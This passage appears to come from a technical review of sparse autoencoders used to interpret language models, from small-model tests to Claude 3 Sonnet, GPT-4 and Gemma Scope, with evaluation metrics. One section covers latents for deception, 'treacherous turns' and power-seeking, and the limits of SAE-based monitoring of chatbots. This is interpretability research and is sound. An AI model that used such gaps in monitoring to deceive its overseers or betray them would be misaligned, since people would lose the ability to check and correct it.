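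*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested four published SAEs that other groups had trained on general text. The test used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 Small predicts correctly. If an SAE separates the two facts, copying only the "country" latents from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should change the model's answer for the country to Japan but leave its answer for the continent as Europe. Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask to select which latents to copy, and scored each SAE by its average accuracy on the fact that should change and the fact that should stay the same. As an upper reference, they used distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to find the directions that carry each fact.

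| | Score at layer 1 | Score at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 94–96 | 94–96 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Individual neurons | 71–72 | 72–73 |
| The other three SAEs | 43–59 | 39–64 |

The best SAE only matched the raw neurons, and a score of about 70 probably overstates how well either did. To change the country at layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons. The country changed correctly 96% of the time, but the continent stayed right only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask copied 12% of the neurons, and the accuracies were almost the same as before. The mask seems to copy nearly everything in one case and nearly nothing in the other, so the continent is right mostly when the two cities happen to share one. The accuracies for OpenAI's SAE follow the same pattern, so it may hardly have separated country from continent.

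Poor reconstruction may explain some of the lower scores. At layer 1, when one SAE's unedited reconstruction replaced the activation, the model was correct for only half of the cities. The upper reference is also somewhat inflated, because Chaudhary and Geiger tested it on new pairs drawn from the same 40 cities. Still, it shows that directions separating the two facts exist, and none of the four SAEs provided them.

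### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied spelling in Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation at the word. Then they looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the model. Each letter usually had an obvious latent, but in every SAE, these latents classified words less accurately than the probes did.

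In one SAE on the third layer, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various forms, activates instead.

The training loss rewards this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. Every feature has strength 1 when present, and $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$. Now consider a range of SAEs, set by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

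$$\text{encoder rows: } f_1 - \delta f_2,\;\; f_2 \qquad\quad \text{decoder columns: } f_1,\;\; f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent stands for one feature. At $\delta = 1$ the second latent has absorbed the first feature.

| Word | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| "short" | $f_1 + f_2$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$ |

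The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so only the L1 penalty determines which solution has the lowest loss. The latent activations on "short" add up to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption, where one latent fires instead of two. Even the weakest penalty therefore gives this incorrect solution the lowest loss.

This proof lets the second decoder column grow longer than 1, which the usual recipe forbids. With columns of fixed length, latent 2 has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total is

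$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which still falls all the way, from 2 to about 1.41. A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for something else and so improves reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four planted features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one could fire only alongside another, absorption appeared, but the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. Absorption can also be partial. If the general feature varies in strength, its latent still fires weakly to correct the total. If the specific feature appears alone 5% of the time, the general latent drops to 0.67 instead of zero when both are present.

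To show that the same thing happens in Gemma, the team switched off latents one at a time and measured how much less the model favoured the correct letter. For "short", switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. Its decoder column points only slightly along the probe's direction for S (cosine 0.12), but it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, which makes up for the low cosine. After the team removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

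They then counted the cases in which the probe was right, none of the latents for the letter activated, and one other latent with a component along the probe's direction clearly dominated. These cases occurred in all the SAEs they tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The count is conservative because it misses partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that layer the model moves the spelling information to another token.

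Adjusting the usual settings doesn't solve absorption. It was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, but raising L0 made latents fire on too many wrong words. Matryoshka training partly fixes the problem.

Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, is less of a problem than absorption. One Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", and anyone who finds both can combine them. With absorption, a latent looks general but has exceptions that are hard to predict.

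*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word for a different loss of detail, in which a shared "fruit" direction replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. If $k$ of the specific features are active, each adding a detail of size $\alpha$, then $k$ separate latents cost $k\lambda$ in sparsity. One shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

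A weak enough penalty avoids this. It does not avoid the absorption of "starts with S" into "short", because that costs nothing in reconstruction.

### What carried over to larger models

Absorption is the clearest example of successful reasoning from small cases. A calculation with two features described a fault found in hundreds of SAEs on a working language model. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, still uses the first-letter test to measure absorption.

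Many latents in the board-game SAEs were right when they fired but missed some of the cases they should have covered, and the SAEs performed worse than probes wherever researchers had labels. Chanin and colleagues found both problems again in the language model Gemma, at least for SAEs with a low L0.

The grammar test suggested that the choice of latents matters as much as the SAE. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later reached a similar conclusion in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They found that latents that respond clearly to a concept in the input seldom produce it in the output, and that leaving out latents with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

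### Whether the chosen properties are the network's own

All four tests score an SAE against properties that people picked, so an SAE could find the network's real features and still fail. Makelov and colleagues object that the concepts in the board-game and city tests make sense to humans but may not match the model's computation. They accept that their own test has a milder form of this problem.

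Karvonen and colleagues recount that early work on Othello could read the colour of each disc from the network only with a non-linear probe. Linear probes succeeded once researchers asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. An SAE scored on black and white across all moves would have looked bad because it was tested on colour rather than on whose disc it was. In chess, one latent fires for a knight on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it is, because the two squares mirror each other.

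Comparing SAEs with probes addresses part of the objection, since a property that no probe can read doesn't count against the SAE. Interventions address more of it. Makelov and colleagues showed that editing their three attributes changes the model's answers as expected, and that vectors for attributes combining a name with its position behaved like the original ones. But in their follow-up, edits with gated SAEs worked better than edits with plain ones, even though the gated SAEs' latents were somewhat less similar to the handmade vectors, so the handmade dictionary may have missed some of the structure.

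The spelling result is open to the same doubt. Switching off latent 1085 shows that the model uses the S direction when it spells "short", but not that the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two features which the SAE then wrongly merged. The model may store the word as one bundle that includes its spelling, in which case the latent is a fair description. Either way, someone using latent 6510 to find words that start with S will miss "short". Chanin and colleagues are more worried about latents that appear to track bias or deception, where such a gap could matter a great deal and would be just as hard to notice.

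## From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma

Researchers can list some of the features an SAE should find for a board game or a spelling task, but they can't do this for most of what a general language model represents. The first groups to train SAEs on general language models therefore had to choose other criteria for success. They chose most of these in the autumn of 2023, working with models far smaller than the ones people were using.

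### First results on language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose activations have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They cited Conjecture's toy experiments as evidence that an L1 penalty can recover true features, but they had no known true features to compare with, so they tested whether the latents made sense. GPT-4 read samples of text on which a latent fired and wrote a description of the latent. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other text. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the latent's automated interpretability score.

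By this measure, the latents beat individual neurons, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. But the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. The SAEs may work less well in later layers, or the scoring may work less well because later latents are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 didn't see. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents of one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

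Cunningham and colleagues also tried the grammar problem about Mary and John, the year before Makelov and colleagues did. They replaced the values of selected latents with those from a sentence with a different name. They needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for that sentence. The sparsest dictionaries couldn't bring the predictions as close as the others could, because their reconstructions left more out.

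In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more thorough study of a simpler model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens, then trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from its MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The MLP had 512 neurons, and the SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents.

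They had first tried to build networks without superposition, another remedy Elhage and colleagues had proposed. A small calculation shows why they gave up on it. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and the text has four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts, even without superposition.

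Bricken and colleagues checked four latents against short programs that recognise the text the latents seem to respond to. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. Its recall is worse, since it does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where a second Arabic latent fires instead. The correlation between the latent's activation and the program's score was 0.74. For latents that respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), the correlations were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute the last figure mostly to the program, whose definition of base64 was too broad. They picked these four latents because they were easy to check, so the results are weak evidence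 about the rest.

The team could run two other checks because the model took so little compute. They trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, and each of the four latents had a close counterpart there, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the first model with shuffled weights. Many of that SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the team couldn't make sense of the others. This suggests that the richer latents found in the original model reflect something the transformer had learned.

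One member of the team rated a broader sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each at several levels of activity, because many neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while a 0 meant that he couldn't even form a guess.

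Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working and hadn't found one. Toy models with known features had been crucial to their early progress. They also thought the one-layer model might make the method look better than it is, because its latents affect the output almost linearly, which makes its features more likely to be linear. The results on Pythia reassured them somewhat, but Pythia-410M is a tiny model, and nobody knew whether training an SAE on a frontier model was affordable.

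### Training on Claude 3 Sonnet

Seven months later, in May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its website. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model at the time. Anthropic posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, so copies with that date don't contain newer results.

The team used the residual stream halfway through the model. It is smaller than the MLP layers, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract concepts. They also hoped to partly avoid cross-layer superposition, in which a model builds one feature from pieces in several layers. The residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, so it combines the pieces from those layers but not from later ones.

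The SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, with one change to the original recipe:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The sparsity penalty weights each latent's value $z_i$ by the length of its decoder column $d_i$, so the columns no longer need to be fixed at length one.

The team chose the settings using scaling laws, which are regularities in how the training loss falls as compute increases. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, using more latents means training for fewer steps. The team trained many SAEs to find the best split for each amount of compute. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power of compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these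 trends to set the length of the largest run, and a similar trend to set the learning rates.

These laws predict the loss, which is only a proxy for interpretability. Templeton and colleagues relied on it because, at the penalty strength they had chosen, SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents. They also found that a penalty based on the tanh function improved the proxy metrics but made the latents less interpretable, and they didn't know why.

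All three SAEs had fewer than 300 active latents on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents | Dead | Still working, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The last step made the dictionary eight times larger but gave only about four times as many working latents. The figures may slightly overstate how many latents are dead, because a latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead in such a sample even if it worked perfectly.

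The 65% of variance explained is weak evidence that the latents match Sonnet's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on more crowded synthetic data, and three of them explained about as much variance while recovering almost none of the true features.

### What the latents respond to

The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic later used it to make a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge. To check whether such latents fire on the right text, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples for each of four latents, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clear match. Strong activations nearly always matched the latent's description, but weak ones often didn't. For example, the bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

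Some latents are surprisingly abstract. One fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid arguments to a function, so "error in code" describes it better than "typo". Another fires on functions that perform addition. When the team defined a function that only called a second one, the latent fired if the second function added its inputs but not if it multiplied them.

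Many latents also respond to the same concept in different languages. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active one on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in every language the team showed, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. A latent for hidden "backdoors" in software responds to pictures of concealed cameras. Templeton and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign that SAEs keep working on unfamiliar kinds of data. However, they chose the pictures by hand, so the examples show that the latents can respond to images, but not how reliably.

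This evidence doesn't show that Sonnet uses the latents' directions, so the team set latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in its prediction. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet should continue with "Sacramento". The five latents with the largest effect on its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as one would hope.

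Testing every latent this way is slow, so the team also used an estimate that needs only one gradient:

$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the score that the model gives a possible next token. On two example prompts, the estimate had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effect. How strongly a latent fired had a correlation of only 0.12. The Lakers latent was merely the 70th most active on the Kobe Bryant prompt, so someone who read only the top of the list would have missed it. The team calls this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents just described the input or the output and revealed no steps in between.

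### Which concepts are missing

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the largest SAE, however, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for each borough, they gave Sonnet its name and took the five most active latents on the last token. A language model then described what those latents respond to, and a person judged whether any description singled out that borough.

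To find out what decides whether a concept gets a latent, the team repeated the search with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 names in each group. Frequency mattered most. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rare ones didn't. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below

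$$f \approx \frac{1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of working latents. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that this may be related to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary with $N$ working latents covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts has a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

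Under this rule, learning rare concepts takes a great deal of computation. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents, some 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to $N$ and the computation in proportion to $N^2$, which would mean about 7,000 times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. With the methods they had, finding them all in every layer would take much more computation than training Sonnet.

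An SAE may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The measurements are also rough because the team counted a word's occurrences with a simple text search, which can't distinguish the element lead from the verb. And because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, it's unclear whether rare concepts are missing because the SAE seldom saw them or because Sonnet represents them less clearly. Still, the pattern is consistent with the synthetic data, where almost all the features that SAEs recovered were among the most frequent.

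### Latents that look relevant to safety

The team also found latents for biological weapons, insecure code, flattery, racism, deception and the pursuit of power. Some have alarming labels, such as "treacherous turns", in which someone cooperates until they are strong enough to betray their partners. The texts that activate this latent most include a complaint about companies that add advertisements once they dominate a market. The texts that most activate the "biding time" latent are mostly dialogue about waiting for revenge.

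Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many novels needs a way to represent deception, and the latent for it should fire when the model summarises a story about a con artist. So finding a deception latent doesn't show that a model will deceive anyone. It is more useful to know when the latent fires, but the team left most of that for later work. They state that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

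The same caution applies to latents about the model itself. The team asked Sonnet questions such as how it felt, then filtered out latents that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for ghosts, insincere replies of "I'm fine", and artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. This may show that Sonnet's representation of an AI assistant draws on science fiction, but the model could also use a latent about dangerous AI while explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless.

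Using these SAEs to monitor a chatbot has a further problem, because their training data contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users. The latents therefore describe what appears in web pages and similar text, and could miss something that arises only when the model acts as an assistant.

### GPT-4 and the Gemma models

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues reported an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They used TopK, so they didn't have to search for a suitable sparsity penalty, and they too found regular scaling laws. They had no list of the model's true features to check an SAE against, so they tested whether it had latents for features they expected to exist, whether simple explanations fitted the latents' activity, and whether each latent affected only a few things downstream. These scores generally improved as the SAEs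 grew, but Chanin and colleagues found more feature absorption in larger SAEs. GPT-4 also loses some of its capability when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

Outsiders can't run Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 and inspect the activations. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, made independent research possible because the language models and the SAEs are public. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. In each layer, SAEs are trained on the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, and there are over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The widest have about a million latents and were trained on 16 billion tokens, according to the model card.

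Gemma Scope's successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), followed in December 2025. It describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

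| | Language model | Where | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer | MLP | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | one layer | 16 million |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, some of 27B) | three places per layer | 16,384 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | three places per layer | 16,384 to 1 million |

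Several changes in training respond to faults that researchers had found in earlier SAEs. The new SAEs use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption. The sparsity penalty now pulls L0 towards a chosen target $L^*$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(L_0 - L^*\right)^2.$$

This makes L0 easier to control, but researchers still have to choose a target L0 without knowing the correct value. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with several targets between 10 and 150.

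Another penalty discourages latents that fire very often, and it eliminated all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Rarer latents are slightly easier to describe, so this probably makes the dictionary look better. But no single latent can then represent a property shared by more than a tenth of tokens, so if Gemma has features that common, the SAE has to split them up or leave them out.

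For the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Google trained the SAEs further on the models' own replies to users' prompts, which addresses the gap in the Sonnet data. Google also released tools for tracing features across layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates a step of computation instead of describing a single activation. Cross-layer transcoders, available for the two smallest models, do this for all layers at once.

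### The checks that researchers lost

As the models grew, researchers replaced exact tests with looser ones or went without:

| Question | Synthetic data | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the latents point in the true directions? | compare with the known directions | no test | no test |
| Does a latent fire only when it should? | exact count | a program, for four latents | ratings by Claude 3 Opus |
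| Does it fire every time it should? | exact count | the same program | spot checks |
| Which features are missing? | exact count | no test | lists of names, such as boroughs |
| Is L0 right? | known | unknown | unknown |
| Does a retrained model give the same latents? | not needed | yes, for the four latents | no second model |
| Does a model with shuffled weights give similar latents? | not needed | mostly single-token latents | no control reported |
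| What does a latent do to the output? | not applicable | read from the weights | edit the activation and rerun the model |

Some of these losses were unavoidable, because nobody can list Sonnet's true directions, and training a second Sonnet just to compare latents would be too expensive to justify. Others were choices. The program that recognises Arabic would work as well on Sonnet's latents as on the small model's, but Templeton and colleagues wanted to study abstract concepts, for which nobody can write such a program. A control with shuffled weights would have required training another SAE, but not another language model.

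The replacement for recall is the weakest. Templeton and colleagues explain that it is hard to collect text about a concept without bias, and that a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. Absorption is this kind of failure, and Chanin and colleagues could detect it only because they had a probe for each letter. Rating the text on which a latent fires, as Claude 3 Opus did, can't reveal cases where the latent should have fired but didn't.

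A stricter test would replace the real values of the latents with values predicted from their written descriptions alone, then measure how well the language model still works. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens and a dictionary of 100,000 latents. At the same prices, testing the 12 million working latents of Sonnet's largest SAE would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million per text.

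Two years later, after researchers had trained several thousand SAEs, McDougall and colleagues wrote that the field still had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. They had become less interested in designing new types of SAE, and they hoped others would take up open problems such as finding practical tasks on which SAEs could compete with simple baselines.

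## Reconstruction error, sparsity and benchmark scores as measures of quality

With no agreed measure of quality, researchers have mostly compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. They can compute both reconstruction and L0 for any model without knowing its true features. To compare types of SAE, they train several of each type with different sparsity settings and plot reconstruction against L0. One type has a better reconstruction-sparsity trade-off than another if it reconstructs activations better at every L0. Most of the new SAE types proposed in 2024 aimed to improve this trade-off.

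### Loss recovered

Variance explained treats all errors of the same size alike, but a language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the model finish its computation, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They measure this with the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss recovered compares the damage with what happens when zeros replace the activations:

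$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

But zeroing the residual stream is extremely destructive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that doing so at layer 20 of Gemma 7B raises the model's loss from 2.54 to 19.59. A model that guessed uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 possible tokens would have a loss of only about 12.45. So an SAE that reduced Gemma to random guessing would still score 42% at layer 20, and 64% at layer 13, where zeroing does even more damage.

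The score also depends on where in the model the SAE sits. Suppose that an SAE at layer 20 raises the loss by 0.02:

| What the SAE reconstructs | Loss after zeroing it | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 99.9% |
| MLP output | 2.69 | 86% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 33% |

The damage is the same in all three rows. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the plain increase in loss may be more informative, and that the average activation would be a better baseline than zeros. Either change would only rescale the scores of SAEs at the same place in the same model, so it would not affect comparisons between them.

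An SAE can score high on loss recovered even when using its reconstructions is equivalent to losing most of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues found that with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher, a tiny increase compared with the one caused by zeroing the residual stream.

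The loss is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show which of GPT-4's abilities suffered, or that nine-tenths of them disappeared. But an SAE that raises the loss this much is poorly suited to studying the abilities that GPT-4 has and a model trained with a tenth of the compute lacks.

Variance explained can mislead in a similar way. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) describes a common setting in which, as scale increased, variance explained improved but the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well.

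### Better trade-offs

Newer types of SAE clearly improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. At many places in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 7B, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to recover the same share of the loss. The ReLU SAEs had dictionaries 50% larger, so that both types took the same compute to train. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed gated SAEs to remove shrinkage, but removing it explained only a small part of the improvement. When they corrected the shrinkage in a trained ReLU SAE by rescaling its latents, most of the gap remained, so the gated SAEs must also have learned better directions for reconstruction.

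TopK SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as gated ones and did better on next-token loss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later compared seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated and Matryoshka SAEs, with ReLU SAEs last. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences were much smaller.

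It's much less clear whether the better trade-off made the latents easier to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had 12 people judge 342 latents from gated and ReLU SAEs without knowing which were which. Each latent got 0 if the rater couldn't interpret it, 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". The gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, a small gain for an SAE that needs half as many latents. The uncertainty range was 0 to 0.26, so there may be no gain at all.

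The trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is also questionable in principle as a measure of quality. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that an SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but would just be a lookup table. Real dictionaries are far too small for that, but feature absorption similarly saves an active latent without making reconstruction worse.

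### What the reconstructions leave out

The most convenient explanation for reconstruction error is that the dictionary is too small, in which case a larger one would fix it. Gao and colleagues found signs that this is only partly true. Their errors on GPT-4 fitted the curve

$$\text{unexplained variance} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If the curve held that far, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would leave about 15% of the variance unexplained, and no amount of compute would bring the figure below 9%. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise.

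In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the reconstruction errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they used 150,000 activations to fit the linear map that best predicts the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$, then tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this, because it would make the predicted error point along the activation, and the cosine between the two was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn large parts of the activation space.

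The part of the reconstruction error that the linear map can't predict, called nonlinear error, is more worrying. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, larger dictionaries with the same L0 reduced only the linear error, while the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. In other layers, the nonlinear error also shrank a little. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did.

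Engels and colleagues looked for evidence that the nonlinear error is a different kind of thing and not simply a collection of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. One test uses the length of the error. Suppose an SAE has missed some features whose directions are almost perpendicular, and each feature $i$ is either absent or present with strength $a_i$. The squared length of the error is then roughly

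$$\sum_{i \text{ missed}} f_i^2 = \sum_{i \text{ missed}} a_i f_i,$$

because $f_i$ is always 0 or $a_i$. The right-hand side is linear in the features, so a linear probe on the activation should be able to predict it. Probes did this noticeably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the direction they expected, but they are small, and the SAE could still learn some of the structure in the nonlinear error.

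Replacing the encoder with a greedy search over the same dictionary reduced total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. This error could still come from the dictionary's directions, which the search couldn't change. The nonlinear error contributed to the increase in the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size.

SAE errors appear to harm a language model's predictions about as much as other realistic changes of the same size. In 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damaged predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found that this difference disappeared with a more realistic comparison, in which the activation moves along the difference between two other activations. Language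 models may be less sensitive to random directions, along which their activations don't normally vary much.

### A benchmark with eight metrics

Karvonen and colleagues argued that no single number was good enough and that researchers should measure several properties that users of SAEs care about. They trained more than 200 SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and a small model, Pythia-160M, giving all of them the same data in the same order. Their benchmark includes these eight metrics:

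| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model predicts text from reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | how well a written description predicts which passages activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | how well a probe detects a concept from only the $k$ most relevant latents |
| Feature absorption | how much of a word's first letter is carried by latents other than the main ones |
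| RAVEL | whether swapping latents changes one fact, such as a city's country, but not others |
| Unlearning | how well suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether a few latents isolate an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether different concepts use different latents |

SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one case, its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The benchmark then sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

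$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If zeroing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the ideal is 95%, the score is 20/35, or 0.57.

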